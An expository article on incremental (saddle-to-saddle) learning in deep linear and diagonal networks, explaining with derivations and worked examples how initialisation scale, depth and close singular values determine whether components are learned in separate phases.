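# How initialisation scale, depth and data separate the learning phases of deep models

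## What does it mean for a deep model to learn its components in separate phases?

In incremental learning, a deep model fits one part of its task while the other parts stay near zero, then fits the next part, and so on until it accounts for the data. This pattern is also called sequential learning or saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Researchers study it mainly because it may explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still predict well on new data. If training passes through simple models before complicated ones and stops once the model fits the data, it tends to stop at a simple model. How clearly the pattern appears depends on the size of the starting weights, the number of layers and the amount of data.

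### Linear networks and their components

Most of the exact theory concerns linear networks, which lack the nonlinear functions that normally sit between layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so a network with $L$ layers turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, where

$$W = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1$$

is the end-to-end matrix. The hidden layers are wide enough for $W$ to be any matrix of the right shape. Extra layers therefore add nothing to what the network can compute, but they change how it trains. As Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, show, a loss that is bowl-shaped as a function of $W$ almost always stops being so as a function of the separate layers.

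Any matrix can be written as a sum $W = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$, where the numbers $\sigma_r \ge 0$ are the singular values and the unit vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the left and right singular vectors. The $r$-th term takes the part of the input along $v_r$, scales it by $\sigma_r$ and sends it out along $u_r$. A component is one singular value together with its two vectors. The rank of $W$ is the number of nonzero singular values. A low-rank matrix is simple in the sense that relatively few numbers specify it. A 100×100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but 975 numbers are enough to specify one of rank 5.

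Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving all weights a small step downhill. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow a smooth curve that can be analysed with calculus. The initialisation scale is the size of the starting values, either of the individual weights or of the end-to-end matrix. For example, three layers that each start at 0.1 times the identity matrix give an end-to-end matrix of 0.001 times the identity. Many proofs assume a balanced initialisation, meaning that neighbouring layers satisfy $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$. Gradient flow preserves this equality, and small random weights satisfy it approximately.

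A network with two weights is enough to show what a saddle and a plateau are. Suppose the network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. At $a=b=0$ the derivatives, $b(ab-1)$ and $a(ab-1)$, are both zero, so gradient flow started exactly there never moves. But raising both weights to a small $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon^2)^2$. The origin is therefore a saddle, a point with zero gradient from which the loss decreases in some direction. The direction in which training leaves the saddle is called the escape direction. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so the loss barely changes for a long time, and this flat stretch is called a plateau. With three or more layers, the second derivatives at the origin are also zero, which makes the saddle even flatter (a "non-strict" saddle).

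In their survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), Wendin and Altafini describe the loss landscape of linear networks with squared loss and enough data. It has many saddles, but every minimum is global, and the loss at each saddle corresponds to the singular values that the network has already learned. They contrast networks initialised near the origin, which learn the singular values sequentially, with networks initialised far from it, which learn them all together. For wide enough networks, initialisation far from the origin gives the lazy regime, in which the model behaves almost like a fixed linear model and shows no preference for low rank.

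### Three kinds of data, and a sparse counterpart

Suppose the data come from an unknown matrix $W^*$. Under full observation, the loss is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries, $\tfrac12\|W-W^*\|_F^2$. In matrix sensing, the learner has only $m$ numbers $y_i = \langle A_i, W^*\rangle$, each a weighted sum of the entries of $W^*$ with weights from a known measurement matrix $A_i$. Matrix completion is the special case where each $A_i$ picks out a single entry, as in a table of film ratings with most ratings missing.

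When every entry of the matrix is observed, only one matrix fits perfectly, so the only open question is how training reaches it. With fewer independent measurements than entries, infinitely many matrices fit perfectly, and the path training takes determines which one it reaches. Isotropic measurements connect the two cases because they weight errors in every direction of the matrix equally. Gaussian random measurements do this on average, so averaging the loss over them gives the full-observation loss, but a finite sample gives equal weights only approximately.

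The diagonal network, a still simpler model, predicts $\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$ from features $x_i$. Each feature weight is a product of weights across layers, for example $\sigma_i = w_i^N$ at depth $N$. A component is one feature weight, with no singular vectors. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), incremental learning leads to few non-zero coordinates in a diagonal network, just as it leads to few non-zero singular values in a fully connected linear one. Diagonal networks are useful because any problem that appears in them cannot be caused by rotating singular vectors.

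### A typical run

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, trained linear networks to complete a random 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 of its entries. With two or three layers and a start near zero, each singular value of the end-to-end matrix grew slowly until it reached a threshold, then grew quickly. The change from slow to fast growth was sharper with three layers than with two, and the final matrix had a few large singular values and many small ones. The same pattern appeared when they used 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset.

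The equation for a single singular value accounts for this shape. Under full observation, with two layers and a suitable start, $\sigma$ grows towards its target $\sigma^*$ according to

$$\dot\sigma = \sigma(\sigma^*-\sigma).$$

If the target is 3 and $\sigma$ is 0.001, $\sigma$ grows at a speed of about 0.003. Halfway to the target, at 1.5, the speed is 2.25, about 750 times as fast. Close to the target, the second factor slows the growth again, so $\sigma$ follows an S-shaped curve over time. A one-layer model obeys $\dot\sigma = \sigma^*-\sigma$ instead. If its singular values all start from zero, they have covered the same fraction of the distance to their targets at any given time, so the model doesn't learn them in steps.

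Steps in the loss follow from steps in the singular values. Let the targets be 3, 2 and 1. Before any component has grown, the loss is $\tfrac12(9+4+1)=7$. It drops to 2.5 once the network has the first component, to 0.5 with the second and to 0 with the third, with a plateau before each drop. (Real plateaus slope a little, since the waiting components are small but not zero.)

Diagonal networks also learn in separate phases. In an experiment in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), a three-layer diagonal network with starting values around $10^{-4}$ moved from saddle to saddle in distinct stages. By default, the network learned features in order of their correlation with the output, but unequal starting weights could change that order. Whether the largest components are learned first therefore depends on the balance of the starting weights as well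 as on the data.

### Where the idea comes from

*Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the training equations of linear networks for special starting weights. In these solutions, the error stayed nearly flat for long periods and then dropped rapidly. The networks learned each component of the correlation between inputs and outputs along its own S-shaped curve, with stronger components learned sooner. This established the order in which components are learned, but not how completely one is learned before the next begins.

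In *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) answered this question for the limit in which a two-layer network's starting weights shrink to zero. They rescaled time because smaller starting weights delay learning. In this limit, each component follows a step function, staying at zero until it jumps to its fully learned value. Between jumps, the network equals the best possible fit of its current rank, which is the solution given by a classical statistical method called reduced-rank regression. They also proved a version for ordinary gradient descent with finite step sizes and showed that a one-layer model does not learn its components in such a sequence.

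Their theorem assumes that the input correlations and the input-output correlations have nearly the same singular vectors, and they checked this on image datasets. On a scale where 0 means that the assumption holds perfectly, the violation was about 0.03 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for a reduced ImageNet. For the stronger assumption of earlier work, that inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the violation was around 0.7 on all three. This is decent support for the theorem's assumption about the data, but the check does not cover its other idealisations (no nonlinearity, two layers and vanishingly small initial weights).

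No real training run starts from infinitely small weights, so Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied finite starting values and models of any depth. They therefore needed a definition that allows learning phases to be more or less separate. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) later conjectured, in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, that training from very small weights passes near a sequence of saddles of increasing rank.

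### When two phases count as separate

From a finite start all components grow all the time, so it would be useless to demand that the second stay still while the first converges. Gissin and colleagues set two tolerances instead. Take two values $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ with targets $\sigma_i^* > \sigma_j^* > 0$ and a common starting value below $\sigma_j^*$. Choose $s$ between 0 and ¼ and $f$ between ¾ and 1. The learning of the two values is $(s,f)$-incremental if at some time $t$

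$$\sigma_j(t) \le s\,\sigma_j^* \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_i(t) \ge f\,\sigma_i^*.$$

At some moment, the larger value has reached the fraction $f$ of its target while the smaller value is still at most the fraction $s$ of its own.

Two invented runs each have targets 10 and 4. With $s=0.1$ and $f=0.9$, a run passes the test if, at some moment, the larger value is at least 9 and the smaller is at most 0.4.

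| Step | Run A, larger | Run A, smaller | Run B, larger | Run B, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 3.8 |

Run A passes at step 300. Run B fails because its smaller value crosses 0.4 before step 200, when the larger is still below 6. Both values only ever rise, so it cannot pass at a later step. It would fail even with the loosest tolerances (just under ¼ and just over ¾). Yet in Run B, as in Run A, the larger value is ahead throughout, and both runs head for the same two targets. Having an order is a much weaker property than having separate phases, and a plot of rising curves can easily suggest separate phases when it shows only an order.

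Whether a run counts as learning in separate phases also depends on the tolerances. Run A fails if $s=0.05$ and $f=0.95$, because its smaller value passes 0.2 before its larger value reaches 9.5. Leakage is a more direct measure. It is the size that later components have already reached when an earlier one gets near its target. The leakage is 0.3 at step 300 of Run A, and between 1.9 and 2.8 when the larger value in Run B passes 9.

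### Time overlap and component shift

Components can interfere with one another in two ways, each of which can occur without the other. Time overlap means a second component starts to grow before the first has nearly converged, as in Run B. Component shift means components that had already settled change their values or directions when another one joins them.

Overlap without shift happens under full observation. Gissin and colleagues proved that if every layer starts at the same small multiple of the identity, and $W^*$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, each singular value follows

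$$\dot\sigma_i = \sigma_i^{2-2/N}(\sigma_i^*-\sigma_i)$$

at depth $N$. No other singular value appears in the equation, and the singular vectors stay fixed. Two components with targets 3 and 2.9 will rise almost together, and each will trace exactly the curve it would have traced alone.

A weight learned in one phase can change in a later phase even when the phases don't overlap. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, as the initialisation scale tends to zero, a two-layer diagonal network jumps from saddle to saddle, and each saddle is the best fit for its current set of non-zero weights. For example, a regression might have two features with true weights 2 and 1, unit variance and correlation 0.5. The network first stops at the best fit using only the first feature, whose weight is 2.5 because it also accounts for the part of the second feature that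 correlates with it. When the second feature becomes active, the weights move to 2 and 1, so the first weight drops by 0.5 although the two phases are separate. If the features were uncorrelated, the first weight would reach 2 and stay there. In more complicated problems, a weight can return to zero after becoming active.

The matrix version of this is greedy low-rank learning (GLRL), the algorithm that Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) use in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* to describe gradient flow from very small weights. GLRL fits a rank-1 matrix until progress stops, then adds one small new column to the factor and trains all the columns, old and new. An older greedy method, Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, keeps its old directions fixed and readjusts only their coefficients, whereas GLRL can also change the directions. GLRL's phases don't overlap in time,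 but each new phase can change everything learned so far.

Gissin and colleagues saw such movement in matrix sensing with a 50×50 matrix of rank 4. When the dataset was very small, all the active singular values changed at the start of every new phase. Their $(s,f)$ test was not designed for this situation, because it assumes that values only rise and measures each against a single target, whereas the first weight in the regression example has two candidates, 2.5 and 2. The test detects time overlap but not component shift. Both kinds of interference can still occur in the same run. Gissin and colleagues point out that the phases must be far enough apart for the old singular values and vectors to finish rearranging before the next component begins to grow.

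## How does a smaller initialisation separate the phases?

A smaller start delays every component, but it delays weak components more than strong ones, and it leaves the duration of each rise unchanged. The phases therefore move apart as the start shrinks. They do so slowly, because the gap between them grows only with the logarithm of the starting size. For two-layer models under full observation, a short calculation gives all of this exactly. (Extra layers change the growth law, and partial observation makes the components depend on one another.)

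### The growth of a single component

Suppose first that the starting weights already use the singular vectors of the target matrix, which makes the start "aligned". Each component then has one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second, and different components don't interact. Let $\mu$ be the component's target and $\sigma = ab$ its current singular value. Gradient flow on the loss $\tfrac12(\mu-ab)^2$ gives

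$$\dot a = b(\mu-ab), \qquad \dot b = a(\mu-ab).$$

By the product rule, $\sigma$ changes at the rate $(a^2+b^2)(\mu-\sigma)$. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so $a^2+b^2=2\sigma$ and

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(\mu-\sigma).$$

Saxe and colleagues derived the equation this way. The version in the previous section has no factor of 2 because Gissin and colleagues divide the loss by the number of layers, which only slows training.

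The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio $\sigma/(\mu-\sigma)$, which compares what the network has learned of the component with what remains. The logarithm of this ratio grows at the rate $2(\mu-\sigma)+2\sigma = 2\mu$, which is constant. So if $\sigma$ starts at $\alpha$,

$$\frac{\sigma(t)}{\mu-\sigma(t)} = \frac{\alpha}{\mu-\alpha}\,e^{2\mu t}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{\mu}{1+(\mu/\alpha-1)\,e^{-2\mu t}}.$$

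This S-shaped curve is the logistic curve. Here $\alpha$ is the initialisation scale of the end-to-end matrix, and each individual weight starts at $\sqrt\alpha$.

The component reaches half its target when the ratio equals 1, at time $\ln(\mu/\alpha-1)/(2\mu)$. For small $\alpha$ this is $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\mu)$ plus a constant. To climb from a tenth of the target to nine tenths, the ratio must go from 1/9 to 9, which takes $\ln(81)/(2\mu)$, or about $2.2/\mu$, and doesn't depend on the starting size.

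A logarithmic scale makes the difference clearer. While $\sigma$ is small, $\ln\sigma$ rises at the constant speed $2\mu$. All components have about the same distance to climb, roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)$, and components with large targets climb it faster. Dividing $\alpha$ by ten lengthens everyone's climb by 2.3. The final stretch, where the component becomes visible and then converges, stays as long as it was. For two targets $\mu_1>\mu_2$, the gap between the half-way times is therefore

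$$\frac12\left(\frac1{\mu_2}-\frac1{\mu_1}\right)\ln\frac1\alpha + \text{constant}.$$

This also explains the step functions that Gidel and colleagues found in the limit of vanishing initialisation. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) uses the logistic equation as its running example and measures time in units of the logarithm of one over the starting value. As the starting value shrinks, the rise stays just as gradual in ordinary time but takes up a smaller share of the rescaled axis, and in the limit it becomes a step. With the equation above, the step comes at rescaled time $1/(2\mu)$, which is ¼ for a target of 2 and ½ for a target of 1.

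### An example with targets 2 and 1

The next table follows from the logistic formula. Its last column gives the leakage when the larger component reaches 1.8, or 90% of its target.

| Start of $W$, $\alpha$ | Start of each weight | Larger is half-way | Smaller is half-way | Gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
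| 0.001 | 0.032 | 1.90 | 3.45 | 1.55 | 0.12 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | 2.48 | 4.61 | 2.13 | 0.041 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 3.63 | 6.91 | 3.28 | 0.0042 |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 4.78 | 9.21 | 4.43 | 0.0004 |

In every row, the larger component takes 1.10 units of time to climb from a tenth to nine tenths of its target, and the smaller one takes 2.20. Once $\alpha$ is small, dividing it by ten adds about 0.58 to the gap. The two rises almost coincide at $\alpha=0.1$, but a long plateau separates them at $\alpha=10^{-8}$.

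Leakage shrinks more slowly than $\alpha$, in general like $\alpha^{\,1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$, because the smaller component keeps growing throughout the time the larger one takes to grow. With targets 2 and 1 the exponent is ½, so reducing leakage tenfold requires dividing $\alpha$ by 100. With targets 1.1 and 1 the exponent is only 1/11, and the same reduction requires dividing $\alpha$ by $10^{11}$.

### The largest start that passes the test

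The $(s,f)$ test of Gissin and colleagues sets a definite threshold for this separation. With $s=0.1$ and $f=0.9$, a run with targets 2 and 1 passes if the smaller component is at most 0.1 when the larger one reaches 1.8. In the table, the leakage falls from 0.12 at an initialisation of 0.001 to 0.041 at $10^{-4}$, so the boundary lies between these two values.

The exact value comes from the two ratios. When the larger component reaches 1.8 its ratio is 9, so $e^{4t} = 9(2-\alpha)/\alpha$. At the boundary, the ratio of the smaller component is 1/9 at this same time, so $e^{2t} = (1-\alpha)/(9\alpha)$. Squaring the second equation and setting it equal to the first gives

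$$\alpha(2-\alpha) = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{729}, \qquad \alpha = 1-\frac{27}{\sqrt{730}} \approx 6.85\times10^{-4}.$$

Each weight then starts at about 0.026, an ordinary value. The threshold falls quickly as the tolerances get stricter, reaching about $5\times10^{-7}$ with $s=0.01$ and $f=0.99$.

Now let the larger target be some $r>1$ while the smaller one stays at 1. If $\alpha$ is negligible next to both targets, the same steps give

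$$\alpha_{\max} \approx \left(9^{\,r+1}\,r\right)^{-1/(r-1)}.$$

For $r=2$ this is 1/1458, or $6.86\times10^{-4}$, so the approximation requires only a moderately small initialisation. It falls to $7.5\times10^{-6}$ for $r=1.5$ and $3.5\times10^{-21}$ for $r=1.1$, where individual weights are about $6\times10^{-11}$. It shrinks this quickly because the exponent has $r-1$ in its denominator. At $r=1.01$ the weights would have to start near $10^{-96}$, far below the smallest positive number that single precision can store.

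At the threshold for $r=1.1$, the smaller component is half-way to its target at time 23.5, compared with 3.6 at the threshold for $r=2$. A start 17 orders of magnitude smaller therefore makes training only about six and a half times as long. That extra time would be manageable, but nobody initialises weights at $10^{-11}$, so two-layer models with close targets will usually learn the components in order but without separate phases.

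Gissin and colleagues bound the threshold from both sides because the equation for it has no convenient solution at general depth. For targets 2 and 1 and the tolerances above, their bounds are about $3\times10^{-14}$ and $7\times10^{-3}$, and the exact value lies well between them. The bounds are too loose to help choose an initialisation, but they have the correct form, with $r-1$ in the denominator of the exponent. Gissin and colleagues also proved a version for two-layer gradient descent with finite steps, which holds when the step size is below about 0.83 divided by the largest target. The dependence on $r$ is still exponential in this version, so it isn't an artefact of infinitely small steps.

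### Starts that mix the components

A random starting matrix does not share its singular vectors with the target, so the components interact at first. Saxe and colleagues tested whether the logistic curves still hold in this case. They trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 orthogonal input patterns, each paired with a vector of 1,000 features, and compared seven of its components with the formula for a starting strength of $10^{-6}$. The formula was a reasonable approximation, though competition between components caused some delay.

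Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, explain why a small initialisation separates the phases so well. They start the first layer at a random matrix and the second at zero, and write $\rho$ for the initialisation scale, which is proportional to the square of the first layer's weights. Early on, gradient flow multiplies the squared weights along a direction with target $\mu$ by about $e^{2\mu t}$, so directions with large targets soon dominate, even while all the weights are still tiny. The misalignment of the $k$ strongest directions shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2(\mu_k-\mu_{k+1})t}$. The duration of this stage does not depend on $\rho$. The alignment is called "silent" because the loss stays at its initial value throughout.

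The singular values grow afterwards. As $\rho \to 0$, the network has learned exactly the singular values above $1/(2s)$ at time $s\ln(1/\rho)$. This is the same timing rule as in the aligned case, because $\mu > 1/(2s)$ means that the time has passed $\ln(1/\rho)/(2\mu)$. A smaller initialisation therefore spreads out the times at which the singular values rise, and gives the directions time to settle before any component becomes visible.

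A limit theorem doesn't say how small is small enough. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, answer this for symmetric models, where $W=UU^\top$ and the target $W^*$ is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Here the end-to-end matrix obeys $\dot W = WW^*+W^*W-2W^2$. Equations of this type (matrix Riccati equations) have known solutions, because a change of variables turns them into linear ones. If $W^*$ is invertible, the solution from any starting matrix $W_0$ is

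$$W(t) = e^{tW^*}W_0\Big(I+(W^*)^{-1}\big(e^{2tW^*}-I\big)W_0\Big)^{-1}e^{tW^*}.$$

The matrix exponential $e^{tW^*}$ keeps the singular vectors of $W^*$ and replaces each singular value $\mu$ by $e^{t\mu}$. If every matrix in the formula is a single number, the formula becomes the logistic curve. Min and Vidal also cover targets with zero singular values. From an aligned start, a component whose target is zero slowly decays from its starting value $\alpha$ as $\alpha/(1+2\alpha t)$.

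From the solution they derive time windows in which the network is close to a low-rank matrix. They fix the shape of the starting matrix, multiply it by a scale $\alpha$, and choose an error tolerance $\varepsilon$. The $k$-th window is

$$\left[\frac{1}{2\mu_k}\ln\frac{C}{\alpha},\; \frac{1}{2\mu_{k+1}}\ln\frac{c}{\alpha}\right],$$

where the constants $C>c$ depend on $\varepsilon$, on the target and on the shape of the start, but not on $\alpha$. The window opens when the $k$-th component has converged and closes when the next one begins to be noticeable. Anywhere inside it, $W$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best rank-$k$ approximation of $W^*$, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. All windows exist if $\alpha$ is small enough that

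$$\frac{\ln(c/\alpha)}{\ln(C/\alpha)} > \frac{\mu_{k+1}}{\mu_k} \quad\text{for every } k.$$

As $\alpha$ shrinks the left side approaches 1, so any set of distinct targets eventually satisfies the condition.

For an aligned start with equal values, the constants are $c=\varepsilon$ and $C=\mu_1^2/\varepsilon$. With targets 2 and 1 again and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the condition requires $\alpha$ below $2.5\times10^{-4}$. The exact logistic curves meet the same tolerance for $\alpha$ up to $3.2\times10^{-4}$, so in this case the condition is only slightly stricter than necessary. At $\alpha=10^{-4}$ the rank-1 window runs from time 3.22 to 3.45, which leaves little time to stop training there deliberately. At $\alpha=10^{-8}$ it runs from 5.53 to 8.06.

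When the starting weights mix the components, the constants are worse and depend on $M$, the larger of the norms of the starting shape and its inverse. A shape that is nearly flat in some direction has a large $M$ and needs a smaller $\alpha$. Extending the result to random starts would still require showing that $M$ stays moderate with high probability, which Min and Vidal leave open. Their proof also requires distinct nonzero singular values and an invertible starting matrix, so the hidden layer must be at least as wide as the target.

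Jiang, Chen and Ding (2022) avoid some of these restrictions in *Algorithmic Regularization in Model-free Overparametrized Asymmetric Matrix Factorization*. They study ordinary gradient descent on rectangular matrices from small random weights, with hidden layers that may be narrower. Their result depends on the relative gap $\delta = (\mu_k-\mu_{k+1})/\mu_k$. To come within a relative error $\varepsilon$ of the best rank-$k$ approximation, the individual weights should start at a scale of about $\varepsilon^{1/\delta}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. When $k=1$, $\delta$ is the exponent $1-\mu_2/\mu_1$ that governs leakage in the aligned example. So even with random starts and finite steps, the starting scale must shrink exponentially in $1/\delta$ as the targets get closer. They found that this scaling predicted their experiments well, but the theorem doesn't specify its constants,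 so it can't be used to calculate an actual starting value.

In one of their experiments, the data were a 250×200 matrix of rank 5 plus noise, and the model was large enough to fit the noise too. From small random weights, gradient descent came close to the best achievable error on the clean matrix and only later fitted the noise, which left a window in which to stop training. From moderate weights, it never came close to that error, so stopping early could not have achieved it.

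### When a small start is not enough

In the aligned examples so far, every component started at the same value. Unequal starting values can change the order of learning, as they can in diagonal networks. Wendin and Altafini's survey includes such a case for a balanced and aligned network.

The logistic formula shows how this happens. Let the component with target 2 start at $10^{-8}$ and the one with target 1 start at $10^{-3}$. They are half-way at times 4.8 and 3.5, so the weaker component comes first, although both starts are small. Now divide both starting values by 100,000. The half-way times become 7.7 and 9.2, and the stronger component leads again. Its higher speed eventually outweighs any fixed handicap, but only if the whole start shrinks in proportion. This is why Min and Vidal hold the shape fixed and vary only the scale. (A component that starts at exactly zero in an aligned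 network stays there for ever, whatever the scale.)

Wendin and Altafini leave open whether learning is always sequential once the components are coupled. Min and Vidal prove that it is for symmetric two-layer models with distinct targets and invertible initialisations, as long as $\alpha$ is small enough for the given shape.

### Close and equal singular values

Close targets make the components less distinct in direction as well as in timing. With an initialisation of about $10^{-8}$ and targets 2 and 1, the bounding factor $e^{-2(\mu_1-\mu_2)t}$ from Martin and colleagues falls to about $7\times10^{-5}$ by the time the larger component reaches half its target. With targets 1.1 and 1, it falls only to 0.19, so the first component to emerge may point along a mixture of the two true directions and turn towards its own later. Component shift can therefore occur from an unaligned start even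 under full observation.

Wendin and Altafini describe a related effect inside the network. When training starts from small random weights, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers align for components whose singular values are well separated, but the balance condition does not force them to align when the values are close. In a simulated five-layer network whose target values were 1.5 apart, the layers approximately aligned. When the target values came in pairs only 0.1 apart, the layers moved towards alignment as the network learned the first value of each pair and away from it as the network learned the second. Each pair still occupied a plane nearly perpendicular to the other components, so the mixing stayed within the pair.

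If two targets are equal, no initialisation is small enough to give them reliably separate phases. The ratio $\mu_{k+1}/\mu_k$ is then 1, and the left side of Min and Vidal's condition is always below 1. The target matrix also does not define the two components individually, since any rotation of their directions within the shared plane describes it equally well, so the pair is better thought of as a single rank-2 step.

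Even so, a plot can show two steps when the targets are equal. Suppose the target is the 2×2 identity matrix, so that both targets are 1. In the closed-form solution, each eigenvalue of the starting matrix then follows its own logistic curve. If these eigenvalues start at $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, the half-way times differ by $\tfrac12\ln 100 \approx 2.3$. Each rise takes about 2.2, so the curves look like two separate phases. But the gap depends only on the ratio of the starting values, so it stays at 2.3 if both are made a million times smaller. With unequal targets, the gap would grow. Repeating a run at a smaller scale is therefore a simple way to tell whether a gap comes from the data or from the initialisation.

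Large matrices often have many singular values close together. With 100 targets spread evenly between 1 and 2, neighbouring values near 1 differ by about one per cent, and the end-to-end initialisation would have to be near $10^{-192}$ to pass the test above. Martin and colleagues study the limit in which the matrix grows infinitely large and its nonzero singular values fill a continuous range, and they shrink the initialisation only after taking this limit. Learning then moves smoothly from the largest singular values to the smallest instead of in separate steps, and the loss falls without plateaus. Without gaps between the singular values, the guaranteed rate at which the leading directions align drops from exponential to $1/t$. The network still learns strong components before weak ones, but their learning phases overlap.

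## Why do deeper models separate their phases at larger initialisations?

A small component grows at a constant percentage rate in a two-layer model, but with three or more layers the rate is lower for smaller components, so a component that is slightly behind falls further behind. For targets of 1.1 and 1, a two-layer model passes the separation test of the previous sections only if the end-to-end matrix starts near $10^{-21}$, while a three-layer model already passes at about $10^{-4}$.

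### Why small components grow so slowly

Take a diagonal network of depth $N$ whose layers all hold the same weight $w$ for a given feature, so that $\sigma = w^N$. The gradient for one weight contains the product of the other $N-1$ weights. A change in that weight then moves $\sigma$ by an amount that contains the same product again. The speed of $\sigma$ therefore contains $2N-2$ factors of $w$, which equal $\sigma^{2-2/N}$. Writing $\mu$ for the target $\sigma^*$, this gives the equation of Gissin and colleagues:

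$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \sigma^{2-2/N}(\mu-\sigma).$$

Under the undivided loss of the previous section the right-hand side gains a factor $N$, and the times below follow that convention.

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the relative growth rate, $N\sigma^{1-2/N}(\mu-\sigma)$. For a target of 1 and a component at $10^{-6}$, the rate is 2 with two layers, 0.03 with three and 0.004 with four. When the component reaches $10^{-3}$, the rate is still 2 with two layers, but has risen to 0.3 with three and 0.13 with four. In deep models, the component therefore stays small for a long time and then rises abruptly.

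The factor comes from multiplying layers together and does not depend on using the squared loss. Arora and colleagues showed that, for any smooth loss, when the layers start balanced, each singular value $\sigma$ changes at a rate of $N\sigma^{2-2/N}$ times the downhill slope of the loss along its component. Gissin and colleagues found the same power of $\sigma$ for diagonal networks trained to classify with an exponential loss.

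### Leakage at each depth

A change of variable makes the waiting stage easy to solve. While $\sigma$ is much smaller than $\mu$ and $N\ge3$, the quantity $\sigma^{-(1-2/N)}$ falls at the constant speed $(N-2)\mu$. It starts at $\alpha^{-(1-2/N)}$, where $\alpha$ is the initialisation scale of the end-to-end matrix, and the component takes off when it gets close to zero. The waiting time is therefore about

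$$T = \frac{\alpha^{-(1-2/N)}}{(N-2)\,\mu}.$$

Two components with targets $\mu_1>\mu_2$ have the same distance to cover. When the first takes off, the second has covered only the fraction $\mu_2/\mu_1$ of it. Solving for its size at that moment gives the leakage for three or more layers, shown here beside the two-layer formula of the previous section:

$$\sigma_2 \approx \alpha\left(1-\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1}\right)^{-N/(N-2)} \quad (N\ge 3), \qquad \sigma_2 \approx \alpha^{\,1-\mu_2/\mu_1} \quad (N=2).$$

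In the two-layer formula, the exponent of $\alpha$ depends on how close the targets are, whereas in the deeper formula their closeness only changes the factor that multiplies $\alpha$. Making the initialisation of a deeper model ten times smaller therefore reduces leakage tenfold, however close the targets are, provided that the leakage is already small.

With targets 1 and 0.9 and $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the formulas give the smaller component a size of 0.25 at depth 2, $10^{-3}$ at depth 3 and $10^{-4}$ at depth 4. Solving the full equations up to the moment when the larger component reaches 0.9 gives 0.60, $9.9\times10^{-4}$ and $1.0\times10^{-4}$. The two-layer formula overstates the separation because the smaller component keeps growing during the larger one's final rise. In the deeper models, that rise is too short compared with the wait before it to matter much.

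### The theorem of Gissin and colleagues

Let $r=\mu_1/\mu_2$, and let $\alpha_{\max}$ be the largest common start that passes the $(s,f)$ test. For two layers, Gissin and colleagues state the bounds

$$s\mu_2\left(\frac{s}{rf}\right)^{\frac{1}{(1-f)(r-1)}} \le \alpha_{\max} \le s\mu_2\left(\frac{s}{rf}\right)^{\frac{1-s}{r-1}},$$

and for $N\ge 3$, with the shorthand $q=(1-f)(r-1)$ and $p=N/(N-2)$,

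$$s\mu_2\left(\frac{q}{1+q}\right)^{p} \le \alpha_{\max} \le s\mu_2\left(\frac{r-1}{r-s}\right)^{p}.$$

The proof compares two times. A run passes if the larger component reaches $f\mu_1$ no later than the smaller one reaches $s\mu_2$. Separating the variables in the growth equation turns this condition into

$$\int_\alpha^{f\mu_1}\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma^{2-2/N}(\mu_1-\sigma)} \;\le\; \int_\alpha^{s\mu_2}\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma^{2-2/N}(\mu_2-\sigma)}.$$

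This has no convenient solution for $\alpha$ at general depth. Gissin and colleagues therefore cancel most of the range that both components cover, from $\alpha$ to $s\mu_2$, and replace the remaining slowly varying factors with their extreme values, which leaves only integrals of $\sigma^{-(2-2/N)}$. With two layers, such an integral is a logarithm, and inverting it puts $r-1$ in the denominator of an exponent. With three or more layers, the integral is a negative power of $\sigma$, and inverting it gives a power of $r-1$.

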